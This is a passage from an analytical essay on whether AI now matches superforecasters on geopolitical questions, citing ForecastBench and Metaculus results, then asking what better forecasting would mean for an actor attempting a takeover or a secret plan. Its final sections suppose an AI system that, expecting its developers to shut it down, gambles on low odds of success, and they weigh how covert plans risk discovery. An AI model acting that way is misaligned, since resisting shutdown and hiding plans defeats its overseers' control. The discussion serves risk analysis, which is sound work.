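In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction about geopolitical forecasting, and contests between AI systems and people have since provided some evidence. The main ones are the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and several competitions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the AI cannot have seen the answers in its training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* lists leaks of answers into training data as a persistent problem in tests on past events.

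Most of the Metaculus figures below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. They compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasters.

| Date | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | Metaculus, professionals against AI | Professionals ahead by 11.3 points per question |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Same | Professionals ahead by 8.9, not significant |
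| First quarter of 2025 | Same | Professionals ahead by 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Same | Professionals ahead by 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Same | Professionals ahead by 1.25, not significant |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench | AI statistically level with superforecasters |
| September 2026 | Metaculus Cup | AI first, second and fifth |
| Summer 2026 | Metaculus, professionals against AI | Professionals ahead by 0.26, not significant |

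Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Harford reports that on ForecastBench they score 68.9, the best specialized AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and unmodified language models just over 61. The AI systems improved faster than Metaculus had expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests, even though de Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts. In the summer contest between professionals and AI, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI.

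The evidence shows that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but not yet that it is ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was premature in claiming that events were already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. The contests also mix geopolitics with science, health and technology, so an AI could match the best forecasters overall and still be better or worse than them on geopolitics.

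Planners need to know what will happen if they act. Such forecasts are harder, and a contest about ordinary events does not test them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" Experts there believed AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because A and B may have a common cause.

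### Where the positions part

In the earlier example, a leader sleeps in one of ten houses. An attacker with enough troops to raid one house succeeds 10 percent of the time, one with enough for five succeeds half the time, and one with enough for all ten does not need to predict where the leader is. People who think totals are enough expect a superhuman AI to have troops for every house, while people who stress unpredictability expect it to have troops for only a few, so that it still has to guess.

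The opponent can respond by adding houses. A growing army never catches up if another house costs less than another raiding party, but eventually wins if it costs more. For submarines and drones, or software and hackers, the relative cost is an empirical question that can't be answered with chaos theory or growth rates, and the answer could change with each new technology.

The positions also differ on how much an actor would lose by failing, which determines what odds it would accept. A government with a secure future has little reason to gamble everything on a 30 percent chance of success, but an AI system that expects its developers to shut it down might take that chance. Low odds for each attempt are less reassuring if there are many attempts. If ten actors each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 percent. Defenders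 would learn from early failures, which should lower the odds for later attempts, unless one of those failures had already done enormous damage.

The remaining disagreement is about what better forecasting would change. On the pinball table, a fivefold improvement in precision extends the forecast by a single bounce. Skill has helped human forecasters much more. The *Hindustan Times* article describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Geopolitics might be less chaotic than pinball over those periods, or ordinary forecasters might have used the available information poorly.

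AI's present advantage in forecasting seems to come mostly from using more information. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and one AI forecaster read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. More information sharpens probabilities for the coming weeks and months, but it does not reveal decisions that nobody has made yet. An actor with only sharper probabilities can choose a better moment to act, but it still has to correct its course as often as before, and in a secret plan each correction risks discovery. If it could predict further ahead, it could make fewer corrections. The Metaculus Cup mainly tests short-range accuracy, because its questions resolve within a season. Questions that take several years to resolve would be a better test of how far ahead AI can predict.
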